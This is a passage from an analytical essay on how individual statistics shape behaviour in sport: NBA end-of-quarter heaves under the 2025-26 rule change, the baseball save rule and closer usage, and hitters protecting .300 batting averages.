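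Any fixed distance can give players a reason to shoot from just beyond it. In an invented example, a player with two seconds left can shoot from 37 feet with a 5 percent chance, or take another dribble and shoot from 33 feet with a 10 percent chance. The closer shot is worth 0.30 points to his team on average, and the longer one 0.15. But only a miss from 33 feet would count against his shooting percentage, so a player who cares about his percentage has a reason to shoot from 37. A count of late shots from just inside and just outside 36 feet would show whether anyone does this.

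### Many more shots, few more points

In the first week of the 2025-26 season, Jamal Murray of Denver got the ball near his own baseline with 2.8 seconds left in the first quarter. As he dribbled, the team's announcer reminded viewers that missed heaves no longer counted. Murray threw the ball 56 feet and it went in.

Many other players did the same. Heaves rose 44 percent in the G League's trial season. In the NBA, the number through the end of November nearly doubled from one season to the next. The figures below come from DNVR, except those for the full 2024-25 season, which come from CBS Sports.

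| Period | Shots counted | Attempts | Made | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013-14 to fall 2025 | from beyond half court | 6,413 | 239 | 3.7% |
| 2024-25, full season | from 36 feet or more, last three seconds of quarters one to three | 640 | 25 | 3.9% |
| 2024-25, through November | heaves, from NBA data | 151 | 3 | 2.0% |
| 2025-26, through November | heaves, from NBA data | 294 | 7 | 2.4% |

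The increase from 151 to 294 heaves is much too large to be luck. If heaves come at random times, the underlying rate could have risen by anywhere from about 60 to 140 percent.

The extra heaves added very few points. Four more of them went in, for a total of 12 points across thirty teams in almost six weeks. If attempts stayed at nearly double the old level for a full season, they would rise from 640 to about 1,250. At a success rate of 3.9 percent, that would add about 24 makes and 70 points, or between two and three points per team over 82 games. Coaches had little reason to argue with their stars over so few points, which may be why they tolerated players passing up these shots for so long.

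Kemper and Liptack's data run through the 2025-26 season. Their abstract on Marginal Revolution reports a rise from taking 58 percent of chances to taking 94 percent. With the same number of chances, that would increase attempts by 62 percent, which is less than DNVR's near-doubling, but random variation could explain the difference. The baselines also differ, since Kemper and Liptack's covers ten seasons and DNVR's only one. Players may also be creating more chances now by hurrying the ball up the floor when they would once have let the clock run out.

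No player has become a specialist in the shot. Screwball's *Longest Shots Made In The 2025-26 Season* lists Murray as the leader in shots made from beyond half court, with two. Jokić led the previous season, also with two.

### Did the rule cause the change?

Players might have taken more heaves in the fall of 2025 because the rule was new and widely discussed. DNVR's counts stop in November, so they can't rule this out. Kemper and Liptack's 94 percent is harder to explain this way. Teams play a little under a quarter of their games by the end of November. Assuming the chances came evenly through the season, even if players took every chance until then, they would have had to take about 92 percent of the rest to average 94 percent.

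Publicity is a more serious rival explanation, because it came with instructions from coaches. Raptors coach Darko Rajaković showed his players the G League numbers in training camp. Thunder coach Mark Daigneault also covered the rule in camp, though he was more concerned that referees be stricter with players who take illegal extra steps before these shots. Some players may have started shooting because a coach brought it up, which he could have done under the old rule.

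Kemper and Liptack found that the effect was smallest among the players with the least efficiency to protect. This is weak evidence that publicity was not the only cause, since players who were already taking most of their heaves had little room to take more. Their finding that the gap between efficient and inefficient shooters collapsed is more useful, because it helps rule out lack of skill as the explanation. Many of the players with the highest field-goal percentages are big men who shoot from close to the basket, and they might have refused heaves because they are bad at them. But the rule did not improve anyone's throw from 50 feet, so if lack of skill had been the reason, these players should still be refusing.

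The G League changed its rule a year before the NBA did, and heaves increased in each league when its own rule changed. This timing also suggests that the rule changes caused the increases, since a general trend toward long shots would have had to reach each league just as its rule changed. However, the G League figure is only a percentage that Rajaković passed on to his players, and DNVR gives no attempt counts.

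Different definitions of a heave could produce a false increase in attempts. Basketball Reference counts shots from beyond half court, as Denver Sports' *NBA changes rule that would've made Jokic one of the best 3-point* (2025) points out, while the rule starts six feet closer, at 36 feet. Jokić made 2 of 22 in 2024-25 by the first definition and 3 of 25 by the second. The 6,413 shots from beyond half court come to a little over 500 a season. Comparing that average with a 2025-26 count of shots from 36 feet or farther would show an increase even if no player had changed his habits.

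The comparison of 294 with 151 probably doesn't have this problem. The NBA supplied both numbers, and they cover the same part of the season. A full-season total of 640 would also mean about 151 by the end of November, which suggests that the league was already counting from 36 feet when it produced the earlier figure.

Together, these findings are better evidence of stat-padding than any available for triple-doubles. Coaches' instructions may explain some of the change, but they seem unlikely to explain most of it.

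### Jefferson's and Lowe's objections

Richard Jefferson, an ESPN analyst who played 17 seasons in the NBA, called the new rule "cowardly" because a player's make still counts in his percentage when his miss doesn't (quoted in CBS Sports, 2025). Dixon (2025) replied that this complaint would carry more weight if players had already been taking the shots. He thought they would have kept refusing without a rule change.

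The league could have met Jefferson's objection by leaving both makes and misses out of the percentage. A player could then have taken a heave when it was best for the team without affecting his percentage, and he would still have wanted the three points. But the two versions differ little, even for Jokić, who took almost twice as many of these shots as anyone else. He made 41.7 percent of his three-pointers in 2024-25. Leaving out his 20 misses from beyond half court would have raised that to 44.4 percent. Leaving out his two makes as well would have lowered it by only 0.4 percentage points, to about 44.0.

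Denver Sports calculates that the 44.4 percent would have moved Jokić from 18th to third among the league's three-point shooters. The old percentage had therefore discouraged a useful shot and also made a player who took it look like a worse shooter than he was. Because of the correction, percentages from 2025-26 onward aren't quite comparable with older ones. Yardbarker estimates that applying the rule to past seasons would raise Curry's career three-point percentage from 42.3 to 42.8.

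Zach Lowe, a basketball podcaster at The Ringer, disliked the rule for another reason. He had enjoyed seeing which players refused to shoot, and he admired those, like Curry and Jokić, who shot anyway. "I liked exposing those players," he said of those who refused, according to the transcript in *Zach Lowe On Why He Hates NBA's New Heave Rule* (Varier, 2025). He mocked them for fearing a drop of 0.001 in their field-goal percentage, which is almost exactly how much one missed heave lowers the percentage of the 160-for-400 shooter.

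Lowe is right that the old rule revealed something about players and that the new one mostly hides it. When players take 94 percent of their chances, a heave is no longer a sign of unselfishness. But it isn't obvious how a team could have used this information. Durant, James, Westbrook and James Harden, who took 18 heaves in 16 seasons, have all won the league's Most Valuable Player award, so a general manager who had turned them down over their heaves would have made a terrible mistake. Passing up so small a gain for the team is weak evidence of how a player behaves when more is at stake. If embarrassment was supposed to change these players, it failed to do so over many seasons.

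Players mostly welcomed the rule. DNVR spoke to eight who approved of it, including Temple and Agbaji. Curry had been taking the shots all along and, according to Bleacher Report's *Explaining the NBA Rule Changes for 2025-26 Season* (2025), thought the rule unnecessary.

Durant, who by Varier's account hadn't taken a heave since 2018, said he probably still wouldn't. He called it a low-percentage shot, said he already took enough bad shots, and added that he would take one if his team were behind and needed it. But a low-percentage shot is bad when it replaces a better one, and a heave at the end of a quarter doesn't replace any other shot. Three points in the first quarter count as much as three in the fourth. Years earlier, he had told Daily Thunder that his decision depended on how well he was shooting that night. If he keeps refusing heaves in the first three quarters, his shooting percentage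 can no longer be a good reason.

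## The save and how baseball teams use relief pitchers

A baseball manager decides when to use a relief pitcher, who replaces an earlier pitcher during a game, whereas an NBA player decides for himself whether to throw up a heave. The manager's decision largely determines whether the reliever has any chance of a save, the statistic that has long shaped relievers' pay and reputations, so it is mostly the manager who responds to this individual metric. From the early 1990s on, most managers kept their best reliever, the closer, to protect a lead in the ninth inning, even if the game had been in more danger an inning earlier.

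A game normally has nine innings. The visiting team bats in the top half of each inning and the home team in the bottom half. A runner who gets all the way around the bases scores a run. A home run, usually a ball hit over the fence, scores the batter and everyone on base.

Baseball Rules Academy's *9.19 Saves for Relief Pitchers* (2020) has the current rule. A pitcher earns a save if he finishes a game that his team wins, gets at least one out, isn't the pitcher who receives credit for the win, and meets one of these conditions:

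- he enters with a lead of no more than three runs and pitches at least one inning;
- he enters with the potential tying run on base, at bat or on deck (next in line to bat);
- he pitches at least three innings.

A pitcher who starts the ninth inning with a three-run lead can give up two runs and still earn a save. But a pitcher who enters in the eighth with a one-run lead and the bases loaded does not earn one if someone else pitches the ninth, even if he allows no runs.

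### From Roth's definition to the 1975 rule

Allan Roth, the Brooklyn Dodgers' statistician, wrote the first formal definition of the save in 1951, according to Sports Illustrated's *How Major League Baseball Adopted the Save—and Changed the Game Forever* (2019). He gave a save to any reliever who finished a win without being the winning pitcher, however big the lead. Relievers soon cited their saves in salary talks. "Saves are my bread and butter," Don Elston of the Chicago Cubs said in 1959.

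That year Jerome Holtzman, who covered the Cubs for a Chicago newspaper, set out to write a stricter definition. He thought Elston was better than Elroy Face of Pittsburgh, who was getting more attention for his 18 wins and one loss. A reliever can give up the lead and still get the win if his teammates then score, and Holtzman believed Face had done this often. Later counts differ. Sports Illustrated says that in five of his wins Face entered with a lead and left without one, while *Save evolves from stat to game-changer* (2017) says that he allowed the tying or go-ahead run in ten. On Bill James Online, the baseball analyst Bill James went through accounts of the games and found at most three wins that Face had taken from another pitcher. James also doubts that anyone criticized Face for this at the time.

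Holtzman's save went to a reliever who faced the potential tying or winning run, or who came into the last inning with a two-run lead and pitched it perfectly. He began publishing save totals in 1960. Baseball tried a version of his rule in 1964, but when the save became an official statistic in 1969, the scoring committee returned to a rule like Roth's. Thornley's *Baseball Scoring Rules Changes Year by Year Since 1950* records that the 1969 rule only required a reliever to enter with a lead and hold it to the end. He could earn a save by getting one out with a twenty-run lead. John Hiller of Detroit, who set a record with 38 saves in 1973, said that some saves were very important and "some are ridiculous."

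For 1974 the committee limited saves to relievers who came in with the tying or winning run on base or at the plate, or who pitched three effective innings. The share of games ending in a save fell from 42 to 27 percent. Most of the drop must have come from the new definition, since relievers hadn't become much worse at protecting leads. They were furious about the change.

The 1975 rule was a compromise, and it has hardly changed since. It allowed a reliever to earn a save by entering with the potential tying run on deck or, more importantly, by entering with a lead of three runs or fewer and pitching at least one inning. Holtzman had wanted to require two innings when the lead was three runs.

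### How much a moment matters

Leverage measures how much the current situation can change a team's chance of winning. Palmer (2018), in *Relief Pitching Strategy*, defines it as the average change in win probability expected from the next play, given the inning, the score and the runners on base. The average over all situations is about 3.6 percentage points. The analyst Tom Tango, who invented the measure independently, divides by this average, so an average situation scores 1. FanGraphs' *Get to Know* reports that 10 percent of situations score above 2 and 60 percent score below 1.

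Suppose a home team is in the field with its closer available. In one game, the score is tied in the top of the eighth, with one out and runners on first and second. In another, the team leads by three runs at the start of the ninth. The probabilities below are from Tangotiger's *Win Expectancy* and describe average teams from 2010 to 2015.

| What happens | Home team's chance of winning: tied eighth | Home team's chance of winning: three-run lead in the ninth |
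|---|---|---|
| Before the next batter | 43.1% | 96.9% |
| He strikes out | 51.4% | 98.7% |
| He walks | 32.0% | 93.3% |
| He hits a home run | 7.2% | 92.9% |
| The half-inning ends with no runs | 60.5% | 100% |

A strikeout adds 8.3 points in the eighth and 1.8 in the ninth. To get a rough figure for leverage, suppose that every batter either makes an ordinary out (70 percent of the time), walks (27 percent) or hits a home run (3 percent). The average change in the eighth is then

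0.70 × 8.3 + 0.27 × 11.1 + 0.03 × 35.9 ≈ 9.9 points,

and the same sum for the ninth gives about 2.4. Divided by Palmer's 3.6, these come to roughly 2.7 and 0.7. The eighth-inning moment is far above average. The save situation is below average, even though it comes in the last inning.

A perfect pitcher in the ninth inning could add at most 3.1 percentage points to his team's chance of winning, because the team is already nearly certain to win. In the eighth, he could add 17.4 points. But only the ninth-inning pitcher can earn a save, because the eighth-inning pitcher entered a tied game and could at best be credited with the win.

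Whether a manager is padding his closer's saves depends on how else he could have used him. If the only alternative in the ninth inning is a weaker pitcher, using the closer raises both his save total and the team's chance of winning. If the manager kept the closer out of a tied eighth inning to have him available for a possible lead in the ninth, he may have gained the closer a save but reduced the team's chance of winning. The closer has done nothing wrong in either case, because every out he gets helps the team.

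### How closers came to pitch one inning

*Save evolves from stat to game-changer* reports James's count of how long top relievers stayed in each game. In the 1950s they averaged 6.12 outs, or just over two innings. The average was 4.72 in the 1980s, then fell to 3.67 in the 1990s and 3.07 in the 2010s. Under today's rule, 32 percent of their outings in the 1950s would have ended in a save, compared with 63 percent in the 2010s.

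FanGraphs' *On the Closer Position* looked at pitchers with at least 30 saves in a season. Their average innings per game dropped from 1.51 to 1.32 around 1986, and stayed between 1.03 and 1.07 every year from 1995 to 2008. The best-known model for this shorter role was Dennis Eckersley of the Oakland Athletics, who had been a starting pitcher until 1987. In 1988 his manager, Tony La Russa, used him mainly for single innings with a lead. Eckersley saved 45 games that year, and within several years nearly every team was using its best reliever much the same way.

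Managers also mostly stopped calling on closers in emergencies. Palmer counted "true save opportunities", in which a reliever enters with his team ahead but more likely to lose than to win because of the runners on base. From 1971 to 1980, teams gave 36 percent of these opportunities to their leader in saves. That share fell to 10 percent in the 1990s and 4.7 percent from 2001 to 2017. Of the 934 opportunities in that last period, 756 came in the sixth, seventh or eighth inning and only 31 in the ninth, so a manager who held his closer until the ninth missed almost all of them.

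Dewan (2013) separates easy saves from tough ones. A save is easy if the reliever pitches no more than an inning and his first batter doesn't represent the tying run, and tough if the tying run is on base when he comes in. By the end of August 2013, Craig Kimbrel of Atlanta, one of the best relievers in the game, had converted 31 of 32 easy chances. No closer in the majors had faced more than four tough chances. The five pitchers with the most easy chances converted 92 percent of them, while the five with the most tough chances converted 10 of 16. Sixteen chances is a small sample, but one would expect pitchers to convert tough chances less often.

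As early as 2004, fewer than 8 percent of saves were tough, according to *Saving Face* (Poserina, 2004). Mariano Rivera of the New York Yankees, who later retired with the record for career saves, had 57 save chances that season. The tying run was on base or at bat in only a third of them, compared with 53.6 percent for the league. Rivera was superb, but he got his 53 saves partly because his chances were easier than average.

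A visiting manager has a particular problem when the game is tied in the bottom of the ninth or an extra inning. One run by the home team ends the game, but his closer can't earn a save until his own team takes the lead. In the fourth game of the 2003 World Series, the Yankees held Rivera back and used Jeff Weaver in a tie. Rivera had allowed 1.66 earned runs per nine innings that season and Weaver 5.99. Alex Gonzalez of the Florida Marlins ended the game with a home run off Weaver. It is hard to see what more important situation the Yankees were keeping Rivera for, though one home run doesn't prove the choice wrong.

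### Did teams hold more leads?

Hooley, Daniels and Andrasik (2018), in *The Specialized Bullpen*, tried to find out with records of 136,395 games from 1921 to 2016. Their article appeared in the journal of the Society for American Baseball Research (SABR). They split the games into three eras: 1921–45, before teams had closers; 1946–90, when closers often pitched several innings; and 1991–2016, the years of the one-inning closer. They describe the sample as games in which a starting pitcher left after at least five innings with a lead. (The 57,468 games from the last era are more than nine tenths of all those played in it, which seems too many for that description, so the sample may be broader.)

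For each era they fitted a logistic regression, a standard way to model a yes-or-no outcome:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × (innings by the starter) + *c* × (lead when he left),

where *p* is the chance that the leading team wins. Before 1946, each extra inning from the starter raised the odds of winning by 127 percent. After 1990 it raised them by 61 percent. One reading is that better relievers made it less costly to take the starter out. But managers often remove a starter because he is in trouble, and that distorts the comparison. The model gives a pre-1946 team only a 37.6 percent chance of winning when its starter left after five innings with a one-run lead, which is a strange figure for a team that was ahead.

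Their simpler comparison ignores when the starter left and asks how often teams with a lead in the ninth inning went on to win.

| Era | One-run lead | Two-run lead | Three-run lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921–45 | 84.2% | 92.6% | 96.8% |
| 1946–90 | 85.9% | 93.7% | 97.6% |
| 1991–2016 | 85.8% | 94.1% | 97.7% |

Almost all of the small improvement came before 1991. When managers turned the multi-inning closer into a one-inning specialist, teams held their ninth-inning leads about as often as before. After 1990, teams held seventh- and eighth-inning leads as often as in the previous era or very slightly less.

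Hooley and colleagues put the gain since 1921–45 at perhaps two or three wins a season, but that looks much too high for the ninth inning. Their figure of 2.6 wins is what one gets by applying the largest improvement, 1.6 percentage points for a one-run lead, to all 162 games. A team doesn't have a one-run lead in the ninth every day. By Palmer's count it has about ten ninth-inning leads of each size a year. Ten leads of each size, multiplied by the improvements in the table, give

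10 × (0.016 + 0.015 + 0.009) = 0.4 wins.

However, a flat record across eras doesn't show that closers are useless. Hitters became stronger and faster, according to the SABR article, so teams may have needed better relief pitching just to keep the percentages where they were.

Comparing pitchers from the same years avoids this problem. Palmer found that when the closer, rather than someone else, pitched the ninth with a one-run lead, the team's chance of winning was about six percentage points higher on the road and four at home. With a two- or three-run lead, the difference was about two points. Over a season, these differences add up to about one win. Smith (2016) similarly concluded in *The Myth of the Closer* that closers raise a team's chance of winning marginally at best.

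Palmer then simulated games between two teams that differed only in how they used their closers. One team followed current practice. The other brought its closer in from the seventh inning onward when leverage was high, and in the eighth when the game was tied or the lead was one run. The second team won about three more games a season. But its closer pitched 120 innings and the other team's only 72, so some of the gain came from giving a good pitcher more work. The result depends on his pitching just as well with that workload. Fifty relievers threw at least that many innings in a season between 1971 and 1980, so such a workload is possible, though hitters have improved since then and pitchers now throw harder.

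### Arms or saves?

Mike Emeigh, a baseball researcher active in SABR, argues that the save rule had little to do with the one-inning closer. James reprinted his argument in full before disputing it. Emeigh says most teams already had one reliever for the tense late innings by the time the save became official in 1969. In 1976 players gained free agency, the right to sell their services to another team, and salaries rose. Teams then protected their investment in expensive pitchers by using them for fewer innings, mostly cutting the unimportant ones.

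According to Emeigh, the first true one-inning closers were Gregg Olson in Baltimore and Tom Henke in Toronto, both in 1991. Their teams used them this way because of worries about injury. The teams that copied them mostly had aging closers or pitchers who weren't effective for more than an inning. Emeigh points out that Eckersley still entered 20 games before the ninth inning in 1992.

James replied that the change began much earlier. Saves of exactly three outs made up 16 percent of the total in 1975, 23 percent in 1985 and 36 percent in 1989, then jumped to 70 percent by 1999. Baltimore and Toronto can't explain a trend that was well under way before 1991, and the motives of two teams don't show what motivated the others. He agreed that concern for pitchers' health had reduced their workload from 130 or more innings a season to about 60, but he couldn't accept that the closer's job had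 come to match the rule so exactly by coincidence.

James also considered what would have happened if the 1969 rule had required two innings for a save. That requirement would have been reasonable, since Dick Radatz of Boston had pitched at least two innings in 21 of his 29 saves in 1964. If the rule had no influence on how teams used closers, they would still have ended up pitching one inning, and saves would have almost disappeared. James doesn't believe that ace relievers would have given up their saves.

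Bruce Sutter, a brilliant young reliever for the Cubs, tired late in the 1978 season. He allowed 1.68 earned runs per nine innings until early August and 6.44 after that. *The Closer and the Damage Done*, in The Hardball Times, reports that his manager, Herman Franks, said the next spring that he would protect Sutter by rarely using him unless the Cubs were ahead late in the game. The share of Sutter's outings that ended in a save rose from 46 to 60 percent. Franks wanted to protect Sutter's arm, but he still had to choose which innings to give up, and he kept the ones in which Sutter could earn a save.

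Emeigh's explanation accounts better for how many innings closers pitch than for which innings they pitch. In Palmer's simulation, under the rules meant to mirror current practice, the closer pitches the ninth 60 percent of the time with a lead of one to three runs, but only 30 percent of the time when the game is tied in the top of the ninth. In both situations he starts a fresh inning, and the strain on his arm is about the same. By the same rough calculation as in the earlier example, the home team's chance of winning changes by an average of about 7.3 points in the tie, 9.1 with a one-run lead, 4.9 with a two-run lead and 2.4 with a three-run lead. The tie therefore matters more than a lead of two or three runs, but a closer who enters a tied game can't earn a save. This isn't conclusive, because a manager may hold his closer back from a tie in case the game goes on for several innings.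 Still, the save rule makes it easier to explain why the closer is used twice as often with a three-run lead as in a tie. Most likely, teams reduced closers' workloads to protect their health, and the save rule then strongly influenced which innings they still pitched.

### The case for fixed roles

A manager has to decide whether to use his closer without knowing how the rest of the game will go. Baseball Prospectus, an analysis site, examined this choice in a tense seventh inning and found a 47 percent chance that a bigger moment would still come. In an eighth inning with leverage of at least 1.5, the chance was 40 percent. The tied eighth in the example above looks like an obvious place for the closer partly because the example leaves out what might happen later in the game.

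A reliever also has to warm up, and by the time he is ready the crisis may have passed or the lead may be gone. James thinks critics of managers have underrated this. He argues that closers such as Rivera owed part of their success to pitching few innings on a predictable schedule, and that they would be less effective if managers used them whenever leverage was high. If he is right, the gain in Palmer's simulation would be smaller, though nobody knows by how much.

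Some save situations are also better uses for a closer than they look. Baseball Prospectus compared using him to protect a three-run lead in the ninth with using him when the team is one run behind. Protecting the lead is the better use, even though the other game is closer, because a team that trails in the ninth usually loses anyway.

Steve Treder, who wrote the Hardball Times article, gives a less flattering reason for fixed roles. He says people blame a manager for a loss if he used his relievers in an unusual way, but they blame the pitcher if the manager followed the usual pattern. This would make the one-inning closer attractive even to a manager who didn't care about saves, and it could explain why the practice lasted so long with so little gain in wins. Fixed roles also take up places on the roster. Palmer found that the average team carried 10 pitchers in the 1990s and almost 13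 in 2017, which left less room for substitute hitters and fielders.

### What a save costs

Saves affect pay directly through salary arbitration. If a player with roughly three to six years in the majors can't agree on a salary with his team, a panel can choose between his figure and the team's. Pitcher List's *Closing Arguments* compared eligible relievers' median salaries with their saves in the previous season. Teams that wanted to keep a reliever's salary below $5 million did best to keep him under 20 saves. Pitchers with 20 saves are usually better than those with fewer, so not all of the extra money is for the saves themselves.

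This gives the team and the pitcher opposite interests in his save total. The pitcher wants to close games, and his agent may complain if someone else does. The team may want its younger pitchers to do the same work without earning saves. Once a pitcher is past arbitration and has a fixed salary, more saves don't raise what the team owes him the next year unless his contract includes a bonus for them.

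The Tampa Bay Rays, one of baseball's lower-budget teams, are the most suggestive example. Alex Colomé saved 84 games for them in 2016 and 2017, reached arbitration, signed for $5.3 million and had left by the middle of 2018. Emilio Pagán led the team with 20 saves in 2019, and the Rays traded him that winter. Diego Castillo had 14 saves when they traded him in 2021, before his first year of arbitration. In 2022 no Rays pitcher had ten saves. The team later signed Pete Fairbanks to a long contract that covered his arbitration years, so it could then let him close without having to pay him more later. But the Rays trade many players before they become expensive and are also known for unusual tactics, so their record fits more than one motive.

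Across the league, Pitcher List found that pitchers past arbitration recorded the most saves in each season from 2020 to 2022. Over the previous decade, the share of saves going to pitchers in their arbitration years had slowly risen, the opposite of what a team trying to hold down pay would want. The article suggests that teams started paying closer attention when the pandemic cut their revenue in 2020. That is plausible, but three seasons, one of them very short, are limited evidence. Pitcher List also counted young players as past arbitration if they had signed long contracts early in their careers, so some of the shift could come from teams signing their young closers to such contracts and keeping them in the same role.

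### Most teams in 2026

By late April 2026, 23 games into the season, 86 pitchers had at least one save, according to *Are traditional closers becoming extinct?* (2026). That was the most at that stage of any season since 2000, ahead of 77 in 2022. Only six of the thirty teams had gotten all their saves from one pitcher. San Diego, one of the six, had used Mason Miller only in save situations or in the ninth inning of tied games in his first 11 appearances. In each of the four previous seasons, more than 200 pitchers had recorded a save, which had never happened before 2022.

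These counts exaggerate the change somewhat, because a team with a regular closer may still need someone else when he is tired. Mike Hazen, Arizona's general manager, said that nobody now uses a closer three days in a row in April, so every team needs a backup. Seventeen Arizona pitchers earned saves in 2025, a record that was due in large part to injuries and that Hazen didn't want to repeat.

Executives mostly explained the change by leverage, meaning that they would rather use their best reliever in the eighth inning against the other team's best hitters than in the ninth against its worst. One of them traced the idea to Andrew Miller, who was the Yankees' closer in 2015 and the next year pitched whenever he seemed to be needed, first in New York and then in Cleveland. In the 2016 playoffs he pitched more than one inning in all ten of his appearances. But an executive is unlikely to tell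 a reporter that he moved a pitcher to the eighth to keep the pitcher's salary down, and Pitcher List warned that leverage could become a convenient excuse for doing so.

If better measures are behind the change, teams should move their best relievers into the tense seventh and eighth innings whatever their contracts. If pay is the reason, they should do this mainly with pitchers who are in arbitration or about to reach it, while veterans go on closing. The 2026 counts aren't broken down by contract, so they can't show which explanation is right. The spread of saves across so many teams, including rich ones, makes better measures and more rest more likely to be the main causes. Pay probably matters a little, and more for teams like Tampa Bay. Teams changed how they used their pitchers even though the league, unlike the NBA with its heaves, had barely changed the save rule in half a century.

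## The .300 batting average and baseball's scoring rules

A hitter's batting average can depend on when he stops playing. Unlike a closer's save total, which depends largely on when his manager sends him into a game, an average can fall, so a hitter who reaches .300 in the last week of the season can protect it by not batting again.

A player with 150 hits in 500 at-bats and two games left will finish at .300 if he sits out both. If he plays both and gets four at-bats in each, he needs three hits to finish at or above .300, and a true .300 hitter will manage that only 45 percent of the time.

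### How often seasons end at .300

The economists Devin Pope and Uri Simonsohn (2011), in *Round numbers as goals*, found their nearly fourfold gap between finishes at .300 and .299 in major-league seasons from 1975 to 2008. They included only seasons in which a player had at least 200 at-bats. Bill James's count, on Bill James Online, goes back to 1876 and covers players with at least 400 plate appearances (completed turns at bat, including walks). Nakamura (2019), in *Do round numbers always become reference points?*, compared recent major-league seasons with Japanese ones. The first row below is James's and the other two are Nakamura's.

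| League | Seasons | Minimum | Finished at .299 | Finished at .300 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major leagues | 1876–2006 | 400 plate appearances | 107 | 195 | 1.8 |
| Major leagues | 2005–2018 | 200 at-bats | 22 | 57 | 2.6 |
| Japan | 2005–2018 | 200 at-bats | 3 | 28 | 9.3 |

James also lists seven neighboring averages, with about 140 seasons each. Over 131 years of baseball, .300 has about 55 more seasons than that and .299 has about 30 fewer. Arithmetic probably doesn't explain the spike at .300. A hitter can land on exactly .300 after every tenth at-bat, but he can land on .286 (two for seven) after every seventh, and James found fewer .286 hitters than .285 or .287 hitters.

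James's ratio is probably lower than Pope and Simonsohn's because his count includes decades when players seem not to have cared much about milestones. He pooled .300 with several others, such as 20 wins for a pitcher and 200 hits, and compared how many players just made each one with how many just missed. From 1900 to 1939, 389 just made it and 377 just missed. From 1940 to 1979, the totals were 449 and 302. James points out that the Hall of Fame opened in 1939 and probably drew more attention to players' records.

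Nakamura found the bunching only among batters with enough at-bats for their averages to count officially. For the majors he set the cutoff at 400 at-bats, which isn't the current standard, so his comparison there is between regulars and part-time players. Among the Americans who fell short of the cutoff, nine finished at .299 and nine at .300. He suggests that Japanese baseball attaches more importance to batting average. He may be right, but only 31 Japanese seasons ended at the two averages, and chance would often produce a difference between the countries nearly as large.

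Teams don't seem to pay hitters extra for reaching .300. Tanji (2021), in *Reference Dependence and Monetary Incentives*, compared players' averages with their salaries the next year and found no clear jump at .300. After adjusting for age and other measures of performance, he estimated a salary gain of about 3 percent. The estimate is imprecise enough that a 10 percent gain would also fit the data, but it doesn't support the idea that hitters protect a .300 average for the money.

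### Pinch runners and refused walks

On the last day of the 2005 season, David Ortiz of the Boston Red Sox entered a meaningless game batting .299. He struck out, walked, and then singled to reach .300. In his next turn he refused to swing at anything that might become an out, and walked again. His manager, Terry Francona, then replaced him with a runner, according to The Bend Bulletin's *Sniffing .300, hitters hunker down on their final chances* (2010), a reprint of the *New York Times* story on Pope and Simonsohn's study.

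Managers did this long before Ortiz. Johnny Callison was at .301 with two days left in the 1962 season, and his manager, Gene Mauch, gave him only one more at-bat. Mauch told reporters he wanted the young Callison to spend the winter thinking of himself as a .300 hitter. The team may even have gained if this made Callison more confident the next year, though there is no way to check.

A hitter just short of .300 has a reason to avoid walks, because a walk doesn't change his average. Victor Martinez saw .299 on the scoreboard before his last plate appearance of 2007. He was normally a selective hitter, but he recalled that he would have walked only on a pitch "in the dirt or over my head." He singled and finished at .301. Pope and Simonsohn found that none of the 61 hitters who were at .299 before their final plate appearance of the season walked.

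### Did they hit better?

Newspapers reported that 127 hitters who were close to .300 before their final at-bat hit .463 in that at-bat. Pope told the *Times* that the hitter was motivated and his opponent wasn't. The *Times* reported that these hitters were at .299 or .300, while The Daily Pennsylvanian's *hitters connect with average on the line* (2010) reported .298 or .299, which makes more sense because a hitter at .300 doesn't need another hit.

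Scott and Birnbaum note that the study doesn't claim that anyone hit better, though it doesn't rule it out. In their simplified season, hitters whose true ability is .300 get a bonus if they finish at .300 or better after at least ten at-bats. Those with three hits in ten at-bats therefore stop, and the rest continue to twelve.

The following results cover 10,000 such batters and count only at-bats in which a hit would raise the batter's average to .300 or higher in time for the bonus.

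| At-bat | Number | Hits | Is it the batter's last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth, by a batter who is two for nine and gets a hit | 800 | 800 | Yes, he stops |
| Tenth, by a batter who is two for nine and makes an out | 1,868 | 0 | No, he plays on |
| Twelfth, by a batter who is three for eleven | 700 | 210 | Yes, the season is over |

Counting only final at-bats gives 1,010 hits in 1,500, an average of .673. The second row adds 1,868 outs and no hits, which lowers the average to .300 (1,010 hits in 3,368 at-bats).

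In the real records, the average fell from .491 (57 hits in 116 at-bats) to .299 (20 in 67) when Scott and Birnbaum removed the seasons that had apparently ended early.

Deletion is a rough method, despite the neat result. Suppose a manager sends in a pinch runner for a batter who has just singled in the eighth inning of the last game. The batter probably wouldn't have come up again, but his season looks cut short, so the hit is deleted. If he had made an out instead, it would have stayed in the data. Deletion can therefore make hitters look worse than they were. It also removed some seasons that had nothing to do with protecting .300. The 49 deleted at-bats included 37 hits and 12 outs, and a batter who has just made an out and is still below .300 has nothing to protect. With only 67 at-bats left, luck alone could easily move the average by 50 points (.050) in either direction.

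In their other samples, Scott and Birnbaum avoid the problem by choosing at-bats using only what could have been known beforehand, so it doesn't matter whether the batter stopped afterward. They took every at-bat in a team's last two games in which the batter was below .300 and a hit would put him over. These batters had 155 hits in 517 at-bats, an average of .299. They also took the at-bats in which the batter was at .300 or higher and an out would drop him below. Those batters hit .297, with 43 hits in 145 at-bats. Both samples are much larger than the one that gave .299 after the deletions, so they deserve more weight.

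Together they come to 198 hits in 662 at-bats, which is .299, with a margin of error of about 35 points. This rules out anything like .463, but not a small improvement. Some hitters get close to .300 partly through luck, so the group should hit a little below it from then on, perhaps .285. If so, these batters did 14 points better than expected, which is well within the margin of error. If motivation could add 160 points to an average, some of it should show up in the final two games, even if a hitter with a game and a half to go feels less pressure than one who is up for the last time.

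The finding about walks has a similar weakness. A hitter at .299 who walks in the sixth inning still wants his hit, so he will try to bat again, and that walk won't be his final plate appearance. In 2005, Ortiz walked in the third inning while he was at .298 and stayed in the game. Hitters who singled and then stopped, however, add hits to the sample of final plate appearances.

Readers of Lombardi (2011), in *Prince Fielder's Rare Season Ending Walk*, put the usual walk rate at about 8.7 percent of plate appearances. At that rate, the chance of 61 hitters in a row going without a walk is about 0.4 percent. But if the share who got a hit and stopped was the same as in Scott and Birnbaum's sample, only about 42 of the 61 could have walked. The chance of no walks among 42 is about 2 percent, and it is higher if some hitters walked and then batted again. Martinez's account makes it likely that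 some hitters do refuse walks. A count of walks in Scott and Birnbaum's larger samples would be a better test, but they report only hits and at-bats.

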